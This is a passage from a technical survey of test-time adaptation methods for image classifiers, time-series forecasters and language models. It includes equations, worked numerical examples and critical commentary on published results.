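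3. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of every normalisation layer.
4. Take one step, which affects the next batch.

For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues, who proposed the method, used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00025.

They justified using entropy by showing that, on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, low-entropy predictions were more often right and heavier corruption produced higher entropy. But the link is weak. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the change in entropy after adaptation had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the true loss.

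A classifier with two classes shows what the loss does. Let $z$ be the logit, the score that becomes a probability through $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p\,(1-p).$$

If the model gives the leading answer a probability of 0.6, the logit is $z=0.405$ and the gradient is $-0.405\times0.6\times0.4=-0.097$. A step of size 1 raises the logit to 0.503 and the probability to 0.623. After ten such steps the probability is 0.90. The calculation doesn't use the true label. The first step reduces the true loss, $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct class, from 0.51 to 0.47 if the leading answer is right, but raises it from 0.92 to 0.98 if the leading answer is wrong.

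Tent can improve accuracy because all images share $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If each image had its own adjustable logits, Tent could only make the model more confident in its existing answers. With shared parameters, an update that makes the model more confident on clear images also moves the features of unclear ones, and some of those cross over to the correct class. Tent therefore depends on most of its confident predictions being right.

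On ImageNet-C, Tent's average error with a ResNet-50 was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for refreshed statistics alone. The best specially trained model in Wang and colleagues' comparison had an error of 47.4% without adapting. But stronger training could already beat Tent in 2020. Schneider and colleagues report an error of 41.9% for a frozen ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered images, and 35.5% after refreshing its statistics. On street scenes, a segmentation network trained on images from a video game scored 28.8 frozen, 31.4 with refreshed statistics and 35.8 with Tent. Tent had to update only a few weights, because updating all of them never improved on the frozen model. Tent also raised the error of a poor classifier, trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, from 71.3% to 79.8%.

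A model can minimise the entropy loss by giving every image the same confident answer. Mutual information maximisation, one alternative that Liang and colleagues list, adds a term that rewards variety. It lowers the entropy of each prediction but raises the entropy of the average prediction over the batch. For example, class probabilities of 99–1 for one image and 1–99 for another satisfy both aims, because each prediction is confident and their average is 50–50. However, if every image in the batch belongs to the same class, the variety term penalises correct answers.

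### MEMO and agreement between altered copies

MEMO needs only one image. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, make several randomly altered copies of it, average the class probabilities over the copies, and take one gradient step to lower the entropy of that average:

$$\ell=H\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x}_i)\right),$$

where $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_B$ are the copies. The adapted model then classifies the unaltered image, and the next image starts from the source model.

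Averaging the predictions before computing the entropy penalises disagreement between copies. Suppose the model gives "cat" 99% on one copy and "dog" 99% on another. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, so averaging the two entropies would give a loss close to zero. The average prediction, however, is 50–50, which has an entropy of 0.69. The model can reduce this only by making its predictions agree, which is reasonable if the alterations leave the object recognisable.

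Unlike Tent, MEMO updates every weight in the network. It raised accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points over using the model frozen, and by 1 to 4 points on ImageNet-A. Zhang and colleagues also tested a frozen model that averages its predictions over the copies. MEMO beat it by 1 to 10 points on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, so the gradient step matters there. But for networks with batch normalisation, MEMO also mixes in statistics from the test image, and the gains over the frozen model include that effect. The method fails when the model gives the same wrong answer for the copies, because the loss then pushes it further towards that answer.

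### Adjusting the classifier or its outputs

The last layer of an image classifier compares an image's features with one stored vector per class. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes T3A, a 2021 method that changes only these vectors. As test images arrive, T3A groups their features by predicted class and replaces each class's vector with a prototype built from its group, without any gradient steps. If fog shifts the features of all dog images in the same direction, the dog vector shifts with them. But if the model mistakes many foggy dogs for wolves, the wolf vector moves towards dogs.

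LAME changes none of the model's weights and corrects only its output probabilities. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* because they found weight updates fragile. With settings tuned for one kind of test stream, Tent could fall as much as 66 points below the frozen model on another. When the same settings were used across a range of conditions, existing methods did no better on average than the frozen model.

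LAME takes the model's features and probabilities for a whole batch and looks for corrected probabilities $z_i$ that stay close to the original $q_i$ while agreeing between similar images:

$$\min_{z}\ \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(z_i\,\|\,q_i)\;-\;\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,z_i^{\top}z_j .$$

The first term measures how far each corrected prediction is from the original, and $w_{ij}$ is large when images $i$ and $j$ have similar features. LAME solves this by repeatedly multiplying each class probability by $\exp\big(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk}\big)$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. For example, suppose an image has probabilities of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog, and its only neighbour, with weight 1, has 0.1 and 0.9. One round multiplies 0.55 by $e^{0.1}$ and 0.45 by $e^{0.9}$, and after rescaling, the first image's probability of dog is 0.65.

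Boudiaf and colleagues tested LAME on seven datasets and five network designs, and on average it was more accurate than both the frozen model and the weight-updating methods. It works well on video, where neighbouring frames usually show the same objects. It can't accumulate knowledge, because every batch starts from the frozen model's output, and it can't separate two classes whose features the corruption has merged.

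Test-time methods can also correct a model's outputs for label shift. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes how the method ROID estimates each class's frequency from the average prediction $\hat{p}$ over a batch. To keep one unusual batch from ruling out a class, ROID then smooths the estimate to $(\hat{p}+\gamma)/(1+\gamma N_c)$, where $N_c$ is the number of classes and $\gamma$ here sets the amount of smoothing. With ten classes and $\gamma=0.1$, a class with 40% of the average prediction gets an estimated frequency of 25%, and one with none gets 5%.

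### Test-time prompt tuning

Vision-language models have another part that can change. CLIP, the standard example, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained together on images and their captions. To classify an image, it compares the image's features with those of a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. This lets people use CLIP zero-shot on classes they choose.

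Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) replaces the fixed prompt words around the class name with adjustable vectors. For each image, it makes 64 altered views, keeps those the model classifies most confidently, and averages their class probabilities. A gradient step on the prompt vectors then lowers the entropy of this average. Both encoders stay frozen. The loss is essentially MEMO's, but it excludes low-confidence views because a random crop may contain only background.

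Lei, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *MetaTPT* that fixed alterations do not suit every image, so their method learns the alterations as well as the prompts. It runs two loops for each image. The inner loop adjusts a set of geometric transformations, which can stretch, shear, flip or shift the image, so that the transformed views give confident predictions while their features stay close to the original image's. A second set of transformations starts from small rotations and slowly follows the first. The outer loop then updates the prompts so that the two sets of views produce matching predictions and features. Each loop takes a single step in the experiments.

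The table gives accuracy in percent. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings.

| Method | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frozen | 60.86 | 46.09 | 47.87 | 73.98 | 57.20 |
| TPT | 63.45 | 47.94 | 54.77 | 77.06 | 60.81 |
| MetaTPT | 63.87 | 47.97 | 60.04 | 76.73 | 62.15 |

TPT outperformed frozen CLIP on all four datasets. MetaTPT's gain over TPT comes almost entirely from ImageNet-A, and it did slightly worse than TPT on ImageNet-R. MetaTPT's final prediction also adds the model's outputs on the transformed views to its output on the original image, so some of the gain may come from averaging rather than better prompts.

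Tuning prompts to reduce entropy does not always help a model that is already well adapted. MMRL is a version of CLIP with extra vectors trained in advance on ImageNet examples. It averaged 60.59% on these sets without test-time adaptation, 60.29% with TPT and 64.17% with MetaTPT. Lei and colleagues blame the entropy loss, which often produces confident but wrong predictions under difficult shifts.

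### Adapting with a batch size of one

Most of these methods depend on having a batch of images, but a camera or medical scanner may deliver them one at a time. The mean and variance of a single image describe its content as much as its corruption. With a single prediction, Tent can minimise its loss trivially by putting all the probability on the leading class. This is harder in a larger batch because the same weights have to suit many images. LAME has no neighbouring images to use, so it returns the frozen model's prediction unchanged. MEMO avoids the problem by making its own batch, but it doesn't carry over what it learns from one image to the next.

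The method EATA skips uncertain predictions, but this filters out only some of the errors because a model can also be confident when it is wrong. In October 2026, Hwang and colleagues proposed OriTTA, which takes its targets from the geometry of the frozen last layer. Corrupting an image moves its features but not the boundaries between classes, so the boundaries still indicate where each class's features should be.

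OriTTA prepares these targets before any test image arrives. It generates one synthetic image per class by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the model assigns the image to that class. It then chooses a new origin $\omega$ for the feature space:

$$\omega=\arg\min_{z}\ \sum_{c}\mathrm{dist}(z,H_c)^2+\lambda\lVert z-\bar{z}\rVert^2 .$$

$H_c$ is the set of points where class $c$'s score equals the average over all classes, and $\bar{z}$ is the mean feature of the synthetic images. The origin $\omega$ is therefore a point where all classes score almost equally, near the region where real features lie. The ideal point for class $c$ is $\mu_c=\omega+s\,v_c$, where $v_c$ is the direction in which the class's score rises fastest relative to the average and $s$ is the typical distance of the synthetic features from $\omega$.

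At test time, OriTTA takes one image at a time and predicts its class with the current model. It updates the model on that image only if the image's features lie within a cone around the predicted class's axis and are among the closest fifth so far to that class's ideal point. The update changes the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers to pull the features towards the predicted class's axis and away from the others. OriTTA also stores one image per class and regularly pulls their features back to the ideal points, so that classes missing from the stream do not drift. If the model starts giving too many stored images the same label, OriTTA restores the source model.

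Hwang and colleagues tested a WideResNet (a wide convolutional network) on CIFAR-10-C, a smaller WideResNet on CIFAR-100-C, and both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet-C. All images had the highest severity of corruption. They presented the images in random order and restored the source model before each new corruption. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over 15 corruptions. SAR adds safeguards against unstable updates, and DeYO, ReCAP and SaTeen are more recent methods that also minimise entropy.

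| Method, one image at a time | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 46.7 | 25.8 | 24.1 | 51.0 |
| EATA | 56.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 | 62.2 |
| SAR | 56.3 | 44.6 | 35.9 | 57.8 |
| DeYO | 51.9 | 10.5 | 42.9 | 62.9 |
| ReCAP | 48.7 | 2.1 | 46.9 | 65.0 |
| SaTeen | 37.4 | 1.9 | 45.2 | 64.7 |
| OriTTA | 73.4 | 62.2 | 49.6 | 65.6 |

The comparison has no row for the frozen model, so it does not show how much any method gains from adapting. The choice of network matters as much as the choice of method. On the transformer, OriTTA led ReCAP by only 0.6 points, while on CIFAR-100-C several methods scored close to chance. ReCAP's CIFAR scores need some caution because it uses feature statistics that its developers released only for ImageNet, and Hwang and colleagues had to compute their own for CIFAR. They chose OriTTA's constants on the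 ResNet-50 setting, so the other three columns are a fairer test of it.

They repeated the experiment with images grouped by class, and with no restoration at corruption boundaries. OriTTA had the highest average in all 16 combinations. With random order and no scheduled restoration, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 40.8% with OriTTA, 27.3% with EATA and 1.3% with Tent. The transformer was much steadier, at 62.9% with OriTTA and 47.9% with Tent. Some methods' results also varied greatly from run to run. In 100 runs of each method on foggy images with the ResNet-50, accuracy fell below 5% every time with Tent and 66 times with DeYO, but never with EATA, SAR or OriTTA.

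Most of OriTTA's accuracy depends on the pull towards the class axes. Removing it lowered accuracy by 13.9 points on the ResNet-50 with images grouped by class, while removing the pull on stored images lowered it by 0.8. On CIFAR-10-C, where each class arrived as a block of 1,000 images, removing the stored-image term reduced accuracy by 8.0 points. The model's predicted class still determines the target, so a wrong prediction that passes the geometric test reinforces itself. Hwang and colleagues tested only artificial corruptions, not natural shifts such as drawings.

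## Forecasting: learning from outcomes already observed

Once the predicted values are observed, they serve as true labels for past forecasts, so a forecaster can adapt by reducing its actual error instead of a proxy loss. It can also respond to concept shift, which unlabelled inputs may not reveal.

However, the labels arrive late. A forecast's horizon, $H$, is the number of future steps it predicts. With hourly data and $H=720$, the complete outcome takes 30 days to arrive, so the newest fully labelled forecast is a month old. A model that waited for complete outcomes would therefore spend the first month after a regime shift training on the old regime. But the first 24 values arrive within a day. *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced TAFAS, a method based on these partial outcomes. Most later work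 on adapting forecasters extends TAFAS or uses it as a baseline.

### How a frozen forecaster uses recent history

Researchers train a time-series foundation model on a large and varied collection of series, so that it can forecast new ones with its weights unchanged. In the notation that Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) use in *SWIFT*, a zero-shot forecast is

$$\hat{x}_{T+1:T+H}=f_{\theta_0}(x_{T-L+1:T}),$$

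where $\theta_0$ stands for the pretrained weights and the input is the last $L$ values of the series. The model infers the level, the trend and any daily or weekly cycle from those values. If demand falls by 10% and stays there, the window soon fills with lower values and the forecasts follow them down.

Zero-shot forecasting is thus already a form of in-context learning, and updating the weights helps only if it adds something the window does not supply. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a new series can differ from the pretraining data, including its sampling interval, noise and number of variables.

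Most tests of TAFAS and its successors use a different frozen baseline, a small forecaster trained on the first 60 or 70% of a series and tested on the last 20%, usually with only 96 past values as input. These tests measure how much updates help a specialised model as its training data gets older, so they don't show whether updates improve on zero-shot use.

### TAFAS step by step

TAFAS keeps the forecaster frozen and puts a small calibration module on either side of it. The input module adjusts the recent history before the forecaster processes it, and the output module adjusts the forecast. For each variable $c$, such as the temperature of an electricity transformer, the input module computes

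$$\tilde{x}^{c}=x^{c}+\tanh(\alpha_c)\,(W_c x^{c}+b_c).$$

The matrix $W_c$ mixes the time steps of the window, and the gate $\tanh(\alpha_c)$, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how much of the correction to apply. $W_c$ and $b_c$ start at zero, so at first the history passes through unchanged. The output module has the same form.

With hourly data, a 96-hour window and a strong daily cycle, adaptation goes like this:

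1. Find the strongest cycle in the window with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into cycles of different lengths. Its period, here 24 hours, sets how long to wait for partial outcomes.
2. Forecast from the current window and from each of the next 24, as they arrive.
3. After 24 hours, compute the squared error on the first 24 values of the first forecast. Add the squared error on the latest earlier batch of forecasts whose outcomes are complete.
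4. Take a gradient step on the two modules.
5. Recompute all 25 forecasts and replace the values that still lie in the future.

The modules then carry over to the next batch. Kim and colleagues call this test-time adaptation, but it counts as TTT here.

TAFAS was tested with six forecasters on seven datasets covering electrical transformers, exchange rates, illness and weather. At a horizon of 336 steps, it reduced the mean squared error (MSE) of iTransformer, a transformer-based forecaster, by 4.95% on average, and that of the linear model DLinear by 5.20%. At 720 steps the reductions were 5.76% and 6.30%. The results varied a lot. On exchange rates at 720 steps, the error of another linear model fell from 0.836 to 0.583, while that of PatchTST, also a transformer, fell only from 0.845 to 0.844. When iTransformer used a normalisation method called Dish-TS on the same task, TAFAS raised its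 error from 0.919 to 1.529.

On one of the transformer datasets, Kim and colleagues found that adaptation worked better when iTransformer's own weights stayed frozen. Updating all of those weights raised the error from 0.786 to 0.832, while updating only the calibration modules lowered it to 0.704.

TAFAS was also tested on Chronos, an early foundation model, using four datasets that Chronos had not been trained on. The largest reduction in error was 48%, for the middle-sized version on one of the hourly datasets. On data from electrical transformers recorded every 15 minutes, the same version's error fell by 45%, from 1.385 to 0.761. This was still about twice the error of the small specialised forecasters, which scored between 0.367 and 0.398 on the same dataset and horizon without adaptation. The gain was large because Chronos's initial error was high, and current foundation models are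 much harder to improve on.

### Smaller modules and output-only correction

TAFAS has many parameters because $W_c$ has one entry for every pair of time steps. For seven variables and a horizon of 720, the two modules have about 3.7 million. *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues, 2025) introduces PETSA, which replaces each matrix with a product of thin ones, as LoRA does, and cuts the total to about 110,000. PETSA also changes the loss. The new loss penalises large errors less steeply than squared error does, so outliers affect the update less, and it adds terms that compare the cycles and local shape of the forecast with those of the outcome.

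In earlier tests, PETSA had the lowest error 127 times and TAFAS 88 times, though their errors often differed only in the third decimal place. A later comparison in *DBCM* (2026) reverses this ranking. Over 144 settings, it reports average MSE reductions of 2.61% for PETSA, 4.07% for TAFAS and 6.20% for its own method, which separates corrections shared by all variables from those specific to one. PETSA's advantage over TAFAS is therefore mainly its smaller size.

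Other variants change the timing and strength of the updates. DynaTTA adjusts the learning rate according to how far the data have shifted and how unusual the latest loss is. RG-TTA uses a regime detector to decide when and how strongly to adapt. Both address a weakness of fixed learning rates, which adapt the model too slowly after an abrupt change and too quickly in a quiet period. The evidence for both methods is limited, however. Xie and colleagues report that neither has been tested on foundation models, and Im and Kwon (2026), in *COSA*, had trouble reproducing DynaTTA from its released code.

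Im and Kwon's own method drops the input module. COSA takes the frozen forecast $Y^{(0)}$ and a short summary $C$ of recent outcomes, by default ten averages over successive stretches of observed values, and computes

$$\hat{Y}=Y^{(0)}+\tanh(g)\,\big(W[Y^{(0)}\,\Vert\,C]+b\big),$$

where $\Vert$ joins the two lists of numbers. If recent outcomes have been running high, $C$ is high, and the linear layer can learn to raise the forecast. COSA takes three gradient steps per batch and halves the learning rate when the loss rises. A single linear layer did 5.71% better than a two-layer network in this role, probably because there are few recent outcomes to learn from.

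COSA's reported gains are far larger than those of earlier methods. Its two versions reduced the frozen models' error by an average of 13.91% and 17.03% across six datasets and six forecasters. At 720 steps, the better version reduced error by 32.24%.

### Which outcomes a live forecaster would have

These figures depend on exactly when each method gets its labels. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this timing in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* and found problems with both TAFAS and COSA.

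COSA can train on values it is about to forecast, because the forecasts in consecutive batches overlap. With batches of 48 windows and a horizon of 720 hours, for example, the forecasts in one batch cover hours 1 to 767, and the first forecast in the next batch covers hours 49 to 768. If COSA updates on all the outcomes of one batch before forecasting the next, it has already trained on 719 of the 720 values in that first forecast. Im and Kwon describe their procedure as free of leakage, with updates only on outcomes already revealed, but Wang and colleagues point out that COSA's update, as formulated, does not ensure this.

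The exchange-rate results add to the doubt. Wang and colleagues left out the 720-step horizon on that dataset because the test data end before the complete outcomes arrive. COSA trains only on complete outcomes, yet it did best at this horizon on this dataset, cutting iTransformer's error from 0.854 to 0.342. A live forecaster seems unlikely to have had the labels needed for such a gain. COSA's long-horizon results are weak evidence until someone repeats the test with strictly delayed labels.

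The problem with TAFAS is milder. It is scored partly on forecasts that it revised after seeing partial outcomes, whereas the frozen model is scored on its original forecasts. In practice, someone using a frozen model would run it again on the newest window, which by then includes the same observed values. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the future steps that both forecasts cover. A direct forecast from the last window in a batch generally had a lower error than TAFAS's revision of the first forecast, so new values are often at least as useful in the input as they are as labels.

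They then retested the methods using only complete outcomes from past batches. Adaptation still beat the frozen forecasters in most settings, though usually by only a few percent. For DLinear on hourly transformer data at 720 steps, the frozen error was 0.712. TAFAS reduced it to 0.693 using only complete outcomes and to 0.682 when it also used partial ones, so partial outcomes contributed about a third of the original gain. At 96 steps, excluding partial outcomes made no difference. Wang and colleagues' own module, which rescales and shifts each cycle in the signal separately, reached 0.689 at 720 steps with about 11,500 adjustable parameters.

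*AdaNODEs* needs no outcomes at all, which could matter where the true values never arrive. *AdaNODEs* (2026) describes a forecaster built on a neural differential equation, in which a network gives the rate of change of a hidden state $z$. Adaptation inserts a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\gamma$:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=f(\alpha z+\gamma;\theta).$$

Only $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ change at test time, to speed up, slow down or displace the motion. The loss rewards confident forecasts that are consistent with the observed past, so, as with entropy minimisation, the model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. On sequences of a rotating handwritten digit with altered speed, the squared error fell by an average of 9.6% across five levels of shift. The other tests used simple synthetic signals, so it is unclear how well the method would work on real demand or weather data.

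### Fine-tuning on one series' own history

A long series contains many past points at which a forecast could have been made and checked. SWIFT, which Chen and colleagues published in November 2026, turns these points into a small training set for a foundation model each time someone requests a forecast. It requires no new outcomes, since every label comes from before the request.

SWIFT slides a window along the history of the series and compares each position with the latest stretch of the same length. This length comes from the known seasonal cycle or is estimated from the data. SWIFT first rescales both windows to the same mean and spread, so a winter week can match a summer week with the same shape at a different level. It then draws 15 past windows at random, with closer matches more likely to be chosen, and adds the five most recent ones. The values that followed each window serve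 as its label.

SWIFT then takes 15 gradient steps on LoRA matrices. The main loss combines the forecast error with the error in the strongest cycles, and an extra term penalises departures from the frozen model's forecasts. Finally, the method blends the adapted forecast with the zero-shot one. It measures their average relative difference $\Delta$ and gives the zero-shot forecast the weight

$$w=\min\big(\lambda_{\max},\ \sigma\max(0,\Delta-\tau)\big).$$

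For example, if $\tau=0.1$, $\sigma=2$ and the forecasts differ by 30%, the zero-shot forecast gets a weight of 0.4, as long as the cap $\lambda_{\max}$ is at least 0.4. The adaptation is episodic because the next request starts again from the original weights.

Chen and colleagues tested SWIFT on all 24 combinations of four recent foundation models (Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, Moirai-2 and TiRex) and six datasets. They measured error with MASE and WQL. MASE divides the average error of the point forecast by the error, on the historical data, of repeating the value from one season earlier. WQL scores nine quantiles, such as the value the outcome should stay below 10% of the time, so it also reflects whether the forecast's uncertainty is right.

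SWIFT reduced MASE by 6.41% and WQL by 4.83% on average compared with zero-shot use. The table compares SWIFT with few-shot tuning, which here means training LoRA matrices once on the dataset's whole training split, and with Chen and colleagues' own implementation of TAFAS, with ten updates on the preceding windows.

| Method | Combinations with lower MASE than zero-shot | Combinations with lower WQL than zero-shot | Average runtime (seconds) |
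|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot tuning | 50.0% | 20.8% | 51.4 |
| TAFAS | 75.0% | 45.8% | 6.4 |
| SWIFT | 87.5% | 95.8% | 6.8 |

TAFAS usually improved the point forecast but made the quantiles worse slightly more often than better. This is probably because it trains on squared error, which does not penalise a wrong spread, whereas SWIFT trains on the quantiles directly. Xie and colleagues warn that adapting a model also changes its errors, so prediction intervals calibrated before deployment may no longer cover the outcome as often as they should.

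SWIFT was also safer, making only four of the 48 results worse: MASE for Moirai-2 on Texas electricity data, MASE for Chronos-2 on traffic, and both measures for TimesFM-2.5 on traffic. The largest increase in error was 0.7%. TAFAS raised TiRex's WQL on exchange rates by 84% and Moirai-2's MASE on hourly transformer data by 47%.

More than half of SWIFT's average gain in MASE comes from one dataset, Australian electricity demand, where the reductions ranged from 13% to 29%. The average reduction over the other five datasets is about 3%. The zero-shot models did badly on the Australian data, with MASE between 1.8 and 2.4, and even after adaptation their errors were larger than the error from repeating last season's value on the historical data. The gains were smaller still on larger benchmarks, where Chen and colleagues tested only Chronos-2. On 46 tasks from fev-bench, MASE fell by 2.14%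 and WQL by 1.66%. On 24 tasks from GIFT-Eval, MASE fell by 1.25% and WQL by 1.23%.

All these tasks had histories of at least 2,048 points. That is 85 days of hourly data, but more than five years of daily data or 170 years of monthly data, so the results do not apply to most business or economic series.

Finding similar past windows matters more than any other part of the method. Without it, Chronos-2's average reduction in MASE fell from 6.31% to 2.05%, even with the same number of training pairs. Chen and colleagues also describe giving the model the selected windows as extra inputs when it forecasts. They did not test those inputs without weight updates, so some of the improvement may come from better context instead of training.

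Few-shot tuning has the longest runtime, but one training run can serve many later forecasts, while SWIFT repeats its work for every request. The timings exclude any wait for new observations and include no figure for zero-shot use.

### Correcting a forecaster from outside

SWIFT needs access to the model's weights. TAFAS leaves the weights unchanged but must pass gradients back through the forecaster to train its input module. Neither method can be used when a company offers a model only as an online service that takes a history and returns a forecast.

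Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Context of Errors*, handle this case with ORCA, a method that trains a separate, small linear model to predict the forecaster's errors from the recent history and the forecast. If the forecaster tends to underestimate demand after a steep rise, for example, the linear model can learn to add a correction after later steep rises. ORCA retrains the linear model every $H$ steps on stored forecasts and their complete outcomes, favouring recent ones.

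ORCA then mixes the corrected and original forecasts according to their recent errors, $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_b$. The corrected forecast gets the weight

$$c=\frac{e^{-\varepsilon_a/\tau}}{e^{-\varepsilon_a/\tau}+e^{-\varepsilon_b/\tau}}.$$

With the default $\tau=0.1$, the corrected forecast gets a weight of 62% if its recent error is 0.25 and the uncorrected forecast's is 0.30. This weight falls if the corrections start to make the forecasts worse.

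Dai and colleagues tested this on five recent foundation models and eight datasets, averaging over three horizons. MSE fell by 6.3% on average, and it fell in 36 of the 40 model-dataset combinations. The largest reduction was 21.2%, for Moirai-2 on weather data, and the largest increase was 3.3%, for Sundial on hourly electricity transformer data. In a test on six of the datasets, using the history and forecast together as inputs reduced MSE by 6.5% on average, while using only past errors made the forecasts 0.7% worse. So the errors are predictable mainly from the history and forecast, rather than from past errors.

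These gains are about as large as SWIFT's, although the two studies use different measures and datasets. The frozen models received only the latest 520 values, and a longer history might have supplied some of the same information without any training. The study scored only the median forecast, so it doesn't show how the corrections affect the other quantiles. On a powerful GPU, ORCA added 35 to 62 milliseconds per step on average, with a pause of two to four seconds whenever it retrained.

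### Regime shifts in financial markets

Dai and colleagues leave abrupt structural changes to future work, and the standard benchmarks do little to isolate them. Wu, Deng and colleagues studied such changes directly in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (January 2026). They trained networks on daily prices from 2000 to 2016 and tested them on 2020 to 2025, a period that includes the pandemic, high inflation and the recovery. The networks predicted whether the next day's price would rise or fall for SPY and QQQ, two funds that track American share indices, and for the euro–dollar exchange rate.

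The true direction is known a day later, but Wu and colleagues did not train on it. They compared the frozen network with two label-free methods from image recognition. One updates the normalisation statistics. The other takes Tent-style gradient steps, with an added penalty for predictions that change when the input is slightly altered. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | SPY | QQQ | EUR/USD |
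|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 50.4 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| Refreshed statistics | 49.8 | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Gradient steps | 51.2 | 46.3 | 51.6 |

Six years contain about 1,500 trading days, so the accuracy of a method that is right half the time has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/1500}$, or about 1.3 percentage points. The gaps on SPY and EUR/USD are all smaller than that. The 2.2-point gain from refreshing on QQQ is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Only the four-point drop from gradient steps on QQQ is larger than two standard errors.

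Wu and colleagues also ran Diebold–Mariano tests, which check whether the average losses of two methods differ by more than chance would explain. By their convention, a negative value favours refreshing the statistics over keeping the network frozen. The values were −2.78 on SPY, −2.29 on QQQ and +4.35 on EUR/USD. They read all three as significant wins for refreshing, but by their convention the EUR/USD result is a significant loss. If the sign is correct, refreshing helped on two markets and hurt on the third, which undercuts their advice to use it as a safe default.

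Taking gradient steps gave a significantly higher loss than freezing the network on both share funds, even though it gave the highest accuracy of the three methods on SPY. Overconfidence would explain this, because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily and the training objective pushes the network towards confident predictions.

Wu and colleagues also added artificial shifts to hourly transformer data. They report that gradient steps reduced the error under gradual drift, but their summary of the results gives only one method for each type of shift, so readers can't use it to compare methods on the same shift. The hardest case was an abrupt change in the seasonal pattern. Even with refreshed statistics, the squared error was about 22 times that of always predicting the average of the test values.

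## Language models: learning from examples, retrieved text and rewards

A language model can often obtain training data before it answers a question, although, unlike a forecaster, it usually isn't given the correct answer after it responds. Some prompts include solved examples, and a large text collection may contain passages similar to the prompt. Without either, the system can generate many answers and reward the better ones, if it can score them.

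### Training on similar text

*Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (Hardt and Sun, 2023) applied the old idea of local learning to language models. For each test text, the system retrieves similar passages from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. An encoder turns each of the Pile's 210 million training sequences into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts have nearby embeddings. Searching these embeddings across 180 servers takes a little over a second. The system then trains the model on each retrieved passage with one gradient step, or several if the passage is long, using the ordinary next-token prediction loss. It starts with the closest passage, which worked much better than starting with the furthest. After each test text, the system restores the source model.

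The score is the number of bits per byte that the model would need to encode the text,

$$-\frac{1}{B}\log_2 p(\text{text}),$$

where $B$ is the length in bytes and $p$ the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. Lower is better. The table shows results for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, using 50 neighbours.

| Text | Frozen | Frozen, neighbours in the input | Trained on the neighbours |
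|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Code from GitHub | 1.95 | 1.88 | 0.51 |
| Enron company emails | 1.44 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| General web pages | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| BookCorpus2 (books) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The first 20 neighbours gave most of the gain. The gain was much smaller on web pages than on GitHub code, because GPT-2's original training included web pages but not GitHub code, so the neighbours supplied knowledge of code that the model lacked. The comparison with in-context learning favours training, because GPT-2 Large can take in only about 1,000 tokens, too few to fit most of the 50 neighbours, and was not trained to use retrieved passages.

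Hardt and Sun chose the neighbours using the same text on which they scored the model, which could have leaked information about what came next. To check, they retrieved neighbours using only the first half of each text and scored the model on the second half. For the smallest model, with 117 million parameters, the score after training was 83% of the frozen model's, compared with 82% when they retrieved with the whole text. They also tried training GPT-2 Large on the first half of the test text itself, an older technique related to long-context TTT. This lowered the overall score only from 1.07 to 1.03, and the model began to overfit after seven steps.

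### Choosing passages that add something new

The passages closest to a question often repeat one another. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about Michael Jordan's age and number of children. The two closest passages state his age and his date of birth, and neither mentions children. The paper's method, SIFT, chooses one passage about his age and another about his children.

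SIFT estimates how uncertain the answer to a prompt $x^*$ would remain after training on a set of passages $X$:

$$\sigma_X^2(x^*)=k(x^*,x^*)-k_X^{\top}\,(K_X+\lambda' I)^{-1}\,k_X .$$

Here $k$ is the inner product of two embeddings, $k_X$ lists the similarity of each chosen passage to the prompt, and $K_X$ holds the similarities among the chosen passages. At each step SIFT adds the passage that lowers this uncertainty the most. Increasing $\lambda'$ shifts the selection from variety towards closeness to the prompt.

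Suppose that all embeddings have length 1, $\lambda'=0.01$, and the first passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the prompt. Adding that passage lowers the uncertainty from 1 to 0.37. Adding an exact duplicate, which a nearest-neighbour search would choose next, lowers it only to 0.36. If we instead add a passage with a similarity of 0.5 to the prompt and 0 to the first passage, the uncertainty falls to 0.12.

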